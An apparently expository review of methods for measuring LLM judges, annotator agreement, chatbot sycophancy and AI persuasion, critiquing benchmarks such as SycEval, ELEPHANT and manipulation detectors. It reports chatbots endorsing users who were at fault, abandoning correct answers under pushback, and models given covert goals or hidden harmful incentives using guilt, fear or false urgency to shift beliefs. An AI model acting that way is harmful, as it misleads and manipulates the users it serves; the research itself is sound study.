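Measuring agreement between two LLM judges is much cheaper than recruiting people, but the judges may share an error because they learned from similar text, often went through similar training, and usually work from the same codebook. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared eight models with people on a question where shared errors are easy to see. It used posts from r/ChangeMyView, where posters publicly award a "delta" to replies that change their view. The study paired each successful reply with an unsuccessful one to the same post, then asked each model to play the poster and decide whether a given reply had changed the poster's view.

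They also used LLMs to label the type of claim in each post and the appeals to logic, emotion or credibility in each reply. All the scores in this table are kappas:

| Question | Two models | Two people | Model and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the reply appeal to logic, emotion or credibility? | 0.817 | 0.660 | 0.570 and 0.735 |
| Is the claim about facts, values or policy? | 0.751 | 0.450 | 0.454 and 0.683 |
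| Did the reply change the author's mind? | 0.190 to 0.548 | Not applicable | 0.079 to 0.178 |

On the first two questions, the models agreed with each other more than the people did. The labels alone don't show whether the models applied the definitions more consistently or shared tendencies that people don't have.

The models' answers to the third question can be checked against the authors' own reports of whether they had changed their minds. GPT-5.5 matched those reports best, with a kappa of only 0.178. If two models this weak made independent errors, their kappa with each other would be about 0.03. The actual kappas between models were at least six times as high, so the models must have shared much more than a limited ability to predict the authors' decisions.

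Chen and colleagues found some tendencies that the models shared. Replies that used very different words from the original post were more likely to persuade people but less likely to persuade the models. The models were also more easily persuaded when a post contained many words like "I" and "my", but those words made no detectable difference to whether the post's human author was persuaded. Comparing one model with another would show moderate agreement but would not reveal these shared tendencies.

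A delta may be a noisy standard, because it records one person's decision and authors may change their minds without saying so or only after a longer exchange. The models might be agreeing about an argument's general quality, which a single reader's reaction reflects poorly. Even then, their judgments would be the wrong tool for predicting whose mind will change.

Agreement between repeated runs of the same model is even weaker evidence. When Chen and colleagues ran each of eight models three times, GPT-4o-mini was the most consistent, with a kappa of 0.900 across its runs, but it agreed least with people, at 0.079.

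### Disagreement as a difference in perspective

Some researchers think disagreement between annotators can be information rather than a fault in the labels, because people may read the same words differently for good reasons. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) describes two purposes for human labels. Someone training or evaluating a model usually needs one label for each item, so they look for what the annotators have in common. Someone studying the annotators' different perspectives needs the disagreement, and would lose it by training everyone to agree.

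The second approach suits persuasion well. "Think of what your children would want" may sound like a kind reminder to one smoker and a guilt trip to another. Muir and colleagues found such differences in their survey. The low agreement about arguments for banning plastics could also mean that different arguments appeal to different people. On this view, consolidation can replace two honest readings with a compromise that fits neither reader's experience.

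But perspective can't explain every disagreement. Whether a reply contains a statistic doesn't depend on the reader's values, so if two annotators disagree about it, one of them has probably made a mistake. Tired or careless annotators also disagree, and their mistakes can look just like a minority view when there is only one round of labels.

Researchers can separate real differences in perspective from slips by asking the same people to label the same texts again a few weeks later. Real differences should mostly persist, while slips should mostly disappear. Researchers can also check whether the disagreement follows a known difference between annotators, such as age or experience. The alpha of −0.046 between DeepMind's experts and laypeople could be noise, or it could mean that one group consistently sees manipulation where the other sees ordinary debate, because alpha falls when two groups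 use a label at different rates.

If a difference persists, researchers can report it. "Four in ten readers felt pressured by this reply" is more useful than a majority label of "not manipulative", especially to a company whose chatbot talks to millions of people.

### Tests for replacing annotators with a judge

Researchers often justify using an LLM judge by how often it matches the majority human label. That figure is hard to interpret alone, because individual annotators also disagree with the majority at times. Two statistical tests compare the judge with human annotators directly.

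The older method, the Alternative Annotator Test, leaves out each human annotator in turn and checks whether the AI judge agrees with the remaining annotators about as well as the omitted one did. It requires the same people to label every item, which is often impractical.

Omar and colleagues designed their test, AltRA-Test, for data where different people label different items. It works as follows:

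1. Collect at least three human labels for each text. About 100 texts are often enough.
2. Draw a random sample of the texts, with three human labels for each, and calculate alpha.
3. Replace one of the three labels for each text with the judge's label, and calculate alpha again.
4. Repeat this several hundred times to see how much the results vary by chance.

The judge passes if the researchers can be confident that replacing a person raises disagreement, defined as 1 minus alpha, by less than 10%. In terms of alpha, this means:

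> alpha with the judge > alpha with people only − 0.1 × (1 − alpha with people only)

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. Choosing the best prompt for each model raised this to 95. The results depended heavily on the task. For example, every judge passed when rating one set of restaurant reviews.

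On a dataset called Persuasion, none of the 11 judges passed. The three people had an alpha of 0.31, so the formula required an alpha above 0.24 when a judge replaced one of them. The best judges reached 0.18, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which passed on the most datasets overall, reached 0.06.

The test also requires some agreement among the human annotators. Because the allowance grows with human disagreement, a judge that labels at random can pass when the annotators' alpha is below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Below that, researchers should first collect better labels.

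That advice makes a result from Bamberger and colleagues less impressive. They used the older test on their judge, GPT-5 mini, and found that 84.1% of the time it agreed with the other participants at least as well as an excluded person did. But the participants agreed little with each other (their alpha was only 0.118), so this standard was easy to meet. The judge agreed with the majority on 72.0% of pairs, compared with roughly two-thirds at most for the average participant. It may predict the group's preference slightly better than one person picked at random, at least for arguments about plastics.

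A judge can also pass the standard version of AltRA-Test without representing everyone. In simulations where a majority and a minority of annotators held different views, judges that followed the majority passed easily. Omar and colleagues suggest testing the judge separately within each group when researchers know which annotators belong to it. When researchers don't know, they can use a stricter version that also fails judges whose labels are noticeably more consistent than people's, since such a judge may be hiding real disagreement.

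Omar and colleagues could check their test against correct answers for one set of images. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. Persuasion labels have no such correct answers to check against. The researchers acknowledge that any test based on human labels is limited by a bias that people and the model share.

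## Sycophancy: separating undue agreement from correct agreement

Sycophancy is agreement or praise beyond what the facts or the situation warrant. Readers can see from a transcript that a chatbot agreed with its user, but they can't tell whether the agreement was sycophantic without knowing whether the user was right. If someone says that nicotine patches can help people quit, the chatbot should agree. Someone who has started smoking again after three months may need to hear that relapses are common, which is both comforting and true. But reassuring someone that one cigarette a day is harmless would be sycophantic, because it isn't true. A count of agreeing or comforting replies would include all three.

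### Equal agreement, unequal sycophancy

Suppose two chatbots each agree with 80 of their 100 users. Most of chatbot A's users are nurses asking about their own field, and 80 of the 100 users are right. Chatbot B's users repeat health tips from social media, and only 50 are right.

| Illustrative example | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with users who are right | 78 of 80 | 50 of 50 |
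| Agrees with users who are wrong | 2 of 20 | 30 of 50 |
| Total agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement with wrong users | 10% | 60% |

Only chatbot B looks sycophantic, but both chatbots have the same total agreement. Researchers need to measure how often a chatbot agrees with users who are right as well as how often it agrees with users who are wrong, because a chatbot that contradicted everyone would never agree with a wrong user but would still be useless.

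Even agreement with a wrong user isn't always sycophancy. If the chatbot would have given the same wrong answer to anybody, it is simply mistaken. So it also matters what the chatbot would have said if the user hadn't expressed an opinion.

### Questions with known answers

One remedy is to use questions with known answers. SycEval, a 2025 benchmark by Aaron Fanous and colleagues, uses questions about mathematics and medicine. In its basic version, a model answers a question, a scripted user objects, and the researchers check whether the answer changes. They call a switch from right to wrong "regressive" sycophancy and the reverse "progressive" sycophancy.

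Counting only switches from a right answer to a wrong one solves most of the base-rate problem, because the user is wrong in every counted case. This measure assumes that a chatbot should never give in to a user who is wrong, which is sensible for arithmetic but a little strict when the user seems to offer evidence. SycEval's stronger objections include a claim of expertise, a made-up justification and a fake citation. A model that can't look up the citation has some reason to reconsider, so some of the switches the benchmark counts as sycophancy may come from misplaced trust in evidence.

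The wording of the objection can also distort the result. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, examined SycEval's finding that models give in more often when the objection comes before their answer than when it comes after (61.75% versus 56.52% on the mathematics questions). But the two versions differ in more than timing. An early objection has to name a rival answer, since the model hasn't yet said anything to object to, while the two mildest late objections don't name one.

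Gupta and colleagues wrote the missing version, a late objection that names an answer. They then measured the follow rate, which is the share of replies that end up with the user's answer, whether right or wrong. The table gives the changes in percentage points:

| Model and task | Naming an answer | Objecting early instead of late, with an answer named both times |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +45.7 | −14.3 |
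| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | +48.9 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, free-form answers | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, free-form answers | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) |

Once both objections named an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three of the five tests. The free-form results for Llama make it fairly clear that this is because of the naming. Naming an answer raised the follow rate by almost 50 points for the two mildest objections, but by only a few points for the two stronger ones, which already named an answer in SycEval's own wording.

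The other confound is an instruction to answer briefly, which benchmarks include to allow automatic grading. On 36 multiple-choice questions, moving this instruction from the objection to the original question, with slightly different wording, made Qwen2.5-3B give in 19.0 points more often and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often. In the free-form test, moving an identical sentence made Llama give in 5.1 points less often and hardly changed Qwen3-4B's rate. The placement of a formatting instruction could therefore change which of two models looks more sycophantic.

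Gupta and colleagues also recommend reporting harmful and correct switches separately. When the late objection named an answer, Qwen2.5-3B switched to it 43.5% of the time if it was wrong and 77.8% of the time if it was right. At those rates, the model's overall follow rate would be about 47% if it had started out right on 90% of questions, and about 61% if it had started out right on half. A less accurate model can therefore look more sycophantic on the pooled figure just because it makes more mistakes for users to correct.

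All three models in this study are small, and larger ones may be less sensitive to such details. But the mismatch is in SycEval's script, so it affects the comparison of early and late objections for any model.

### Changing only the user's opinion

Political and philosophical questions rarely have an agreed answer. A common test describes a user with a stated opinion and counts how often the model chooses the matching answer. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) uses 300 such questions from each of three surveys, on philosophy, politics and language technology research.

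A model's answers can match users' opinions without any sycophancy. In the political sample, 159 of the 300 users are liberal and 141 conservative. If their opinions fit their politics, a model that ignored what they said and always gave the liberal answer would match 53% of them.

Paired prompts avoid confusing undue agreement with correct agreement by asking the same question twice and changing only the user's opinion. The "mirroring" test in Syco-Bench, which *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) uses, measures how far a model's position depends on the user's. Another test in the same benchmark checks whether the model prefers an idea because the user, rather than someone else, proposed it.

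This method assumes that the user's opinion should make no difference to the answer. That is right for factual questions, such as whether nicotine patches work, but less clearly right for advice, since someone who says they hate wearing patches should probably hear more about gum. A paired test can also miss flattery that doesn't depend on the user's opinion. For example, a chatbot that calls every business plan brilliant, whatever the user thinks of it, would get a perfect score.

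### Comparing chatbots with people

People often ask for advice without stating an opinion that a researcher could reverse. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, designed a benchmark for these cases. They define social sycophancy as protecting a user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the image of themselves that people try to maintain in company. An LLM judge labels whether a reply validates the user's feelings or perspective, whether it is vague where it could give clear guidance, and whether it accepts the assumptions in the question. The score for each label is a difference:

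> score = share of the model's replies with the label − share of human replies with the label

On 3,027 requests for advice, the 11 models differed greatly from the people who had answered the same requests:

| | Models, on average | People |
|---|---|---|
| Validates the user | 72% | 22% |
| Gives indirect advice | 84% | 21% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 88% | 60% |

A score of zero means the model has the same rate as people, so the benchmark treats the human rate as the right amount. But people who answer strangers' questions may offer too little comfort. In one example, a 32-year-old mother asks how to be more confident when making friends. A person suggests a mother-and-baby group, while DeepSeek begins by telling her that her feelings are completely normal. Cheng and colleagues use this reply to illustrate validation sycophancy, but note that affirmation may be helpful here.

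Another dataset, 3,777 statements with doubtful assumptions such as "I still believe he was my soulmate," had no human replies, so the paper uses a baseline of 50%. Models accepted the assumption in 86% of cases, which gives a score of 36 points. Anyone who thinks a chatbot should always challenge such assumptions would use a baseline of zero and get a score of 86. The paper leaves the choice of baseline "to the reader's discretion".

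The case for calling agreement excessive is stronger on 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, because the forum had decided that these posters were at fault. The models still scored 46 points above people, averaged over the three labels. Gemini 1.5 Flash did best, validating posters about as often as people did and accepting their framing 21 points less often.

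That doesn't necessarily make Gemini the better judge. An earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, also used 2,000 posts whose authors the forum had cleared. When models had to give a one-word verdict, GPT-4o and Gemini made opposite errors:

| | Cleared people the forum blamed | Blamed people the forum cleared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 47% |

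Gemini blamed people more readily than GPT-4o did, whether or not they deserved it. GPT-4o agreed with the forum slightly more often overall (72% versus 68%), but a test limited to the wrongdoers' posts would show only that GPT-4o was too lenient.

A model might also clear a wrongdoer because its moral standards differ from those of Reddit users. To check this, Cheng and colleagues applied the paired-prompt method to 1,591 conflicts in which the forum had cleared the poster, using GPT-4o to rewrite each story from the other side. On average, models told both parties that they weren't in the wrong in 48% of the pairs, with rates ranging from 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini to 68% for Llama-3-8B. No consistent moral standard can explain clearing both sides of the same dispute.

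The comparison works only if both stories describe the same events. If the rewriting removes the detail that put someone in the wrong, clearing that person may be the correct answer. Wang (2026), in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. Using only the faithful ones lowered the measured rate of sycophancy by 13 percentage points, though it remained substantial.

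The choice of human baseline led to an exchange in *Science* about *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which several of the same researchers had published there. It found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (Meng, 2026) raised methodological questions about the study, and the blog Simanaitis Says (2026) quotes Meng's doubts about baselines such as highly rated online comments. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, the researchers agreed that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use AI as an adviser, an editor, an assistant and a neutral outside opinion. A good editor, for example, agrees less often than a supportive friend does.

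Scores may also depend on how researchers access the model. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) applied ELEPHANT to the same models through their chat interfaces and through the programming interface researchers normally use, and the scores differed. A benchmark result may therefore not describe what ordinary users see.

### The Social Sycophancy Scale

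Another approach is to ask people how sycophantic a chatbot seems. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire for this with 877 participants across three studies. They began with 30 statements based on dictionary definitions and earlier research. Participants read a conversation between a user and a chatbot, then rated from 1 to 5 how well each statement described the chatbot.

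The researchers used factor analysis, which looks for groups of statements whose ratings rise and fall together. After two studies they had eight statements in three groups, or factors, and a third study with new participants and conversations broadly confirmed this structure. In the second and third studies, the conversations came from chatbots with instructions either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge the user's views. The averages below are from the second study:

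| Factor | What the statements ask about | Told to flatter | Told to challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical Agreement | Supporting the user's viewpoint, not disagreeing, not questioning assumptions | 4.46 | 2.70 |
| Obsequiousness | Excessive flattery, eagerness to please, trying to get into the user's good graces | 3.82 | 2.17 |
| Excitement | Enthusiasm about the conversation, excitement at engaging with the user | 3.93 | 3.51 |
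| Whole scale | All eight statements | 4.09 | 2.70 |

The difference on the whole scale was very large, at 2.3 standard deviations, and was still 1.6 in the third study. Rehani and colleagues call this discriminant validity, but it's a known-groups test, since it compares chatbots that already differ in sycophancy. A test of discriminant validity would also include a chatbot that agrees with users because they're right.

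The scale probably wouldn't measure that chatbot's sycophancy accurately. Despite the name, none of the statements under Uncritical Agreement is about whether the agreement was deserved. Suppose a chatbot correctly agrees with everything a user says, never flatters them and shows average enthusiasm. It could get 5 on the three agreement statements, 1 on the three about obsequiousness and 3 on the two about excitement, for an average of 3.0. The chatbots told to challenge people averaged less than that, 2.70 and 2.92 in the two studies. The scale suits comparisons between chatbots whose users are right equally often, but it doesn't solve the problem of chatbots A and B.

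Three LLM judges also applied the scale, to a larger set of 838 conversations, and all of them separated the two kinds of chatbot. But the results for Excitement cast doubt on Rehani and colleagues' conclusion that automated raters can do what human raters do. People rated the flattering chatbots only about 0.4 points higher than the challenging ones, while the LLM judges rated them 1.9 to 2.2 points higher. The people read a small selection of the conversations, which might explain some of this difference. The judges also seem to have formed one overall impression of each chatbot and applied it to every statement, so researchers who want to compare the three factors should be cautious about using LLM judges.

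### Sycophancy and empathy

People who rated a chatbot as more sycophantic also tended to rate it as more empathetic. The correlation was 0.32 in the second study and 0.24 in the third. The scale may wrongly count warmth as sycophancy, which would be a failure of discriminant validity, or warm chatbots may really be more sycophantic.

The separate factors provide some evidence for a fault in the scale:

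| Correlation with perceived empathy | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| Uncritical Agreement | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Obsequiousness | 0.09 | −0.06 |
| Excitement | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The link between sycophancy and empathy comes from supporting users and showing excitement, which a good listener might also do. Obsequiousness, which is closest to the dictionary meaning of sycophancy, has no clear relation to empathy. Excitement was also associated with greater trust in the chatbot, while obsequiousness was associated with less.

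On the other side, Rehani and colleagues cite experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training LLMs to be warm and empathetic made them more sycophantic. If warmth training makes a model more likely to accept false claims, the link between warmth and sycophancy doesn't depend on a questionnaire. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* rejects a similar criticism of empathy in its title, but its sycophancy test counts matches with the user's opinion.

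Both explanations may be partly right. The correlations also seem to pool data from the flattering and challenging chatbots, and a chatbot that keeps challenging people may come across as cold. A better test would vary warmth and agreement separately. If people gave a high sycophancy score to a chatbot that kindly told them they were wrong, the scale would be at fault.

### Persuasion and sycophancy in the same conversations

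If sycophancy is a means of persuasion, conversations with more of it should change more minds. Frantzi and colleagues tested this in a study of spoken conversations, using an LLM judge to label both persuasion techniques and sycophancy. The 616 participants, all in the UK, rated their view of feminism on a 0 to 10 scale between "has not gone far enough" and "has gone too far". Most then talked to GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes, while a control group recorded their own views. The researchers either told GPT-4o which side to defend or gave it no position.

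Compared with the control group, people moved 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when GPT-4o defended that view, and 0.38 points towards "too far" when it defended the opposite. When GPT-4o had no assigned position, they moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough".

The judge found sycophancy in 98.2% of the conversations without an assigned position and in about 87% of the others. Sycophancy wasn't associated with opinion change, but participants in sycophantic conversations felt that the AI was more aligned with them and more persuasive, and they felt better about the conversation. Frantzi and colleagues conclude that sycophancy affects how people experience a conversation but not their opinions.

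The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weak because few conversations lacked the sycophancy label. If the three groups were about equal in size, only about 40 of the 452 conversations lacked it, and only about three of those came from the group without an assigned position. The estimated effect was −0.05 points, with a margin of error of about half a point. That margin is larger than the opinion changes in two of the three groups, so the study could have failed to detect an effect as large as those changes. The researchers also didn't assign sycophancy at random, and they describe the result as an association.

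The labels also overlap, because praising a user's insight counts as the persuasion technique "validation" and can contribute to the sycophancy label. Validation appeared in 94% to 99% of conversations. Sycophancy rates also did not reflect a large difference in how GPT-4o handled disagreement. They were nearly identical whether it argued "not far enough" or "too far", but when participants disagreed, it addressed their stated reasons in 82.7% of the "not far enough" conversations and only 24.5% of the "too far" ones.

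### Experiments on the effects of sycophancy

The *Science* article by Cheng, Lee and colleagues reports three experiments, involving 2,405 participants, that randomly assigned people to sycophantic or critical AI responses. In two of them, people imagined being in a conflict where Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, then read an AI-written reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the third, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticized their actions. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they thought they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship.

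| Difference between endorsing and critical replies | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with varied writing style | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with varied source | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. About 75% apologized or admitted fault after critical replies, compared with 50% after endorsing ones. Participants still rated the endorsing replies higher in quality and were more willing to use that AI again.

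The first experiment separated warmth from agreement by giving the replies either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. Style had no detectable effect on whether people felt in the right or wanted to make amends. Agreement therefore influenced these judgements whatever the tone, so a measure that scores any warm reply highly would be a poor guide to this harm. In the second experiment, telling people that a human had written the reply made them trust it more but didn't change how much it affected their judgements.

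The experiments compared endorsement only with criticism, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from endorsement making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more willing to apologize. The researchers left out a neutral reply because people often took neutrality as mild approval.

In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault. Some participants may have been right, in which case the endorsing chatbot was correct and the critical one pushed them to apologize when they had done nothing wrong. The live experiment therefore measures the effect of agreement, whether or not it was deserved. The imagined conflicts give better evidence about undue agreement because the forum had already judged the poster to be at fault.

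## Do detected techniques predict who changes their mind?

In the sycophancy experiments, researchers randomly chose which participants read an endorsing reply. Most researchers who count techniques can't randomize, because they label conversations that have already happened. They can still test criterion validity by checking whether conversations with a given label ended in more donations or larger changes in belief. In three recent studies, most labels predicted these outcomes weakly or not at all. The associations that did appear are hard to interpret, because what a persuader says depends partly on how the listener is responding.

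### Strategies and donations in 1,017 dialogues

*How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* reanalyses the charity conversations that Wang, Shi and colleagues collected in 2019. In each one, an online worker asked another to donate part of their task pay to Save the Children, and 53.6% of the listeners did. The outcome is a decision about money, so nobody had to judge it from the text.

Three open-weight models (Qwen3, Mistral Small and Phi-4) each assigned every persuader turn one of the study's 41 strategies or one of nine other labels. Their pairwise kappas were only 0.38 to 0.54, and all three assigned the same label to 34.1% of turns. Kappas were higher, at 0.66 to 0.75, for whether a turn contained persuasion. An expert who reviewed 100 of the labels accepted 84, but accepting a label is easier than choosing the same one independently.

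The researchers grouped the strategies into 11 categories, such as moral appeals and appeals to authority. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no category associated with more or fewer donations. A statistical model using the nine categories that were common enough to include had a pseudo R² of 0.015. Pseudo R² compares a model's fit with that of a baseline that gives every dialogue the same chance of a donation, so the categories accounted, loosely speaking, for 1.5% of the variation in who donated. Given one donor and one non-donor, the model would rank the donor higher 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

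The strategies may still have affected donations. Labels with kappas around 0.5 probably contain many errors, which tend to weaken any real association. The average dialogue also contained 4.4 different strategies, so the model was comparing mixtures of strategies rather than single ones. Persuaders may also have saved their best arguments for reluctant listeners, which would make those arguments look less effective than they were. But the result is good evidence about the counts, since anyone who knew only which categories a persuader had used could barely predict the donation.

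Three individual strategies did show a difference:

| Strategy | Donation rate with it | Donation rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | 32.7% | 56.0% |
| Commitment and consistency | 63.5% | 51.2% |
| Reciprocity | 72.2% | 52.2% |

The gap for guilt was between 23 and 24 points whichever model labelled the dialogues, even though the models often disagreed about which dialogues contained guilt. Qwen3 found it in 104 dialogues, Mistral Small in 35 and Phi-4 in 36, and all three agreed on only 16. The researchers suggest that people resist guilt because it makes them feel their freedom is under threat, and that charities' chatbots might do better without it.

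### Guilt after a refusal

The researchers also mention reverse causation, which could produce the whole gap. One of their examples of guilt includes the question "Don't you want to help stop that?", which people ask when someone seems unwilling to help. A listener who has just offered a dollar is much less likely to hear it, so guilt will turn up more often in conversations that were already going badly.

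Suppose that guilt has no effect on anyone. Of 1,000 listeners, 600 are receptive and donate 75% of the time, while 400 are reluctant and donate 20% of the time. Persuaders try guilt on only 20 of the receptive listeners but on 80 of the reluctant ones:

| Illustrative example | Receptive listeners who donate | Reluctant listeners who donate | All listeners who donate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With guilt | 15 of 20 (75%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 31 of 100 (31%) |
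| Without guilt | 435 of 580 (75%) | 64 of 320 (20%) | 499 of 900 (55%) |

The gap is 24 points, almost the same as in the study. Guilt could even be increasing donations. If it raised the donation rate by five points in both groups, the overall rate with guilt would still be only 36%.

The same process in reverse may make reciprocity look more effective than it is. In the paper's example, "That's great! Every bit helps, I will match your donation myself," the persuader is evidently replying to someone who agreed to give before the persuader used the strategy.

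The timing of guilt appeals fits this explanation, since a persuader has had more time by the end of a dialogue to find out that a listener is reluctant. When guilt appeals first appeared early, 45.9% of listeners donated, compared with 34.3% in the middle and 15.6% late. Only the late rate differed significantly from the rate without guilt appeals. The early rate was also ten points below the rate without them, but it comes from only 37 dialogues, so its margin of error is about 16 points.

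Without adjustment, the odds of a donation were about 62% lower in dialogues with guilt. They were 40% lower when the researchers adjusted for reciprocity and for how positive and interested the listener sounded. That suggests reluctance explains a good part of the gap, but the adjustment could be too large or too small. It averages the listener's replies over the whole dialogue, so if guilt upset people, it removes some of guilt's real effect. If the replies are an imperfect measure of reluctance, some reverse causation remains. Replies from before the first use of guilt would give a fairer adjustment.

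Getting the same result from three annotators doesn't show that appeals to guilt caused persuasion to fail. If persuaders turned to guilt after refusals, every accurate annotator would find it in the conversations that failed.

### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

Akbulut and colleagues point out that if manipulative cues strongly predicted changes in people, developers could estimate a model's effects before release by counting cues. They tested this in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an investment between two funds, or chose between two food supplements. They rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after learning more about the subject. They then faced choices that seemed to have real consequences, such as signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

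Participants were randomly assigned to learn about the subject in one of three ways. About a third read cards with one-sided arguments. Another third talked to Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. The model had a covert goal, such as winning support for the policy, but was instructed not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. For the remaining third, the model also had a covert goal but was instructed to use manipulative cues.

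The LLM judge looked for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, making people doubt their surroundings, making people doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies written with the instruction to manipulate and in 8.8% of those written without it. If cues were spread independently over five replies, about 84% of conversations in the first group and 37% in the second would contain at least one, so the two groups probably had very different experiences.

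Their outcomes differed much less. The researchers recorded whether participants strengthened a view they already leaned towards or switched to the other side, and whether they then acted on it:

| | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened their view | Both chatbots beat the cards, with no clear difference between them | Told to manipulate beat covert goal only, and both beat the cards | Covert goal only did worse than the cards |
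| Switched sides | Both chatbots beat the cards, with no clear difference between them | Both chatbots beat the cards, with no clear difference between them | Told to manipulate beat both covert goal only and the cards |
| Agreed to a further step, such as a petition or an adviser | Both chatbots beat the cards, with no clear difference between them | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Committed money | No clear difference | Both chatbots beat the cards, with no clear difference between them | No clear difference |

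In public policy, more than tripling the cue rate made no detectable difference to the outcomes. The model with only a covert goal beat the cards even though fewer than one in ten of its replies contained a cue. A low cue count is therefore poor evidence that a chatbot won't change people's minds.

The instruction to manipulate made a difference in finance and health, but the researchers counted cues only in public policy, where they had validated the judge. So nobody knows how much the cue rates differed in the other two subjects, or whether the cues caused the extra changes. The policy result also doesn't rule out a modest effect. If participants were spread evenly, each comparison of belief change had roughly 550 people per group and could easily have missed a real difference of five or six points.

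These results support treating propensity and efficacy as separate things to measure. They don't show that manipulative cues are ineffective.

A chatbot can also look weak because the material it is compared with is effective. In health, the comparison cards looked like reviews from a focus group and were unusually effective, while participants found the chatbot repetitive.

### Which cues went with belief change?

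Akbulut and colleagues also correlated individual cues with outcomes. People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model made them doubt their surroundings or maligned other groups.

The researchers call this analysis exploratory and didn't correct it for multiple tests. Four cues and four outcomes make 16 correlations, and all eight cues would make 32. With the usual 5% threshold, one or two of these would probably look significant even if no cue were related to any outcome. The published correlations differ from those in the paper's first version because the team corrected an error in how it had filtered the data.

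Appeals to guilt were associated with failed persuasion in both the charity dialogues and the DeepMind experiments. But like the charity workers, Gemini could see people's replies, and it may also have turned to guilt or fear when someone resisted. Because both studies have this weakness, their agreement doesn't show that guilt made persuasion fail.

The positive correlations could also be due to differences between topics. One policy for Indian participants was a reform of farm subsidies, and an argument in its favour was that middlemen divert cheap fertilizer to factories. On this topic, a model can easily malign the middlemen. If participants were also easier to persuade about it, perhaps because they knew little about subsidies, maligning would correlate with persuasion even if it had no effect.

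The random assignment partly tests whether fear and guilt put people off. The instruction to manipulate made cues far more common, and fear, guilt and maligning were the three most frequent. If fear and guilt put people off, the group that saw more of them should have changed their minds less, unless other cues offset the effect. In public policy, that group changed their minds no less. Either the effects cancelled out or they were small to begin with, and we can't tell which from these data.

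### A chatbot with a hidden incentive

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, studied the everyday advice people ask chatbots for. Their 1,035 participants, from the US and UK, each picked a question on a topic such as money, work or relationships and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges. Before and after the conversation, they rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they believed a related statement, such as "AI can provide emotional support".

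GPT-4o had a hidden incentive in four of the six conditions. The incentive could be harmful, such as making people depend on the chatbot or spend more money, or prosocial, such as encouraging them to seek support from other people or find cheaper options. In half the conditions, GPT-4o also used a profile of the participant. The table shows average belief change, where a positive number means a move towards the incentive:

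| Condition | Without a profile | With a profile |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful incentive | +9.70 | +10.38 |
| Prosocial incentive | −2.77 | −0.36 |

The average for the two neutral conditions combined was +1.44. The profile had little effect, but the kind of incentive made a difference of more than ten points.

This difference is a problem for technique counts, because GPT-4o had the same instructions and the same list of tactics for both kinds of incentive. Shen and colleagues suggest that many people already agreed with the prosocial statements and couldn't agree much more, while the harmful incentives pushed people towards claims they had initially resisted. Technique counts don't measure those initial beliefs, because they are based only on GPT-4o's words.

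The researchers then used GPT-4o to score every conversation with prompts based on existing detectors of manipulation and deception. They correlated the scores with how far people's beliefs had moved in either direction:

| Score | Correlation with size of belief change |
|---|---|
| PersuSafety: overall persuasiveness, 1 to 5 | 0.137 |
| PersuSafety: any unethical strategy | −0.023 |
| MentalManip: manipulation present | −0.022 |
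| CLAIM: manipulation present | 0.039 |
| AI-LieDar: truthfulness | 0.007 |

Only the general rating of persuasiveness had any predictive power, and it was weak. Shen and colleagues conclude that these detectors classify language rather than predict behaviour, but that detecting manipulation is still worthwhile.

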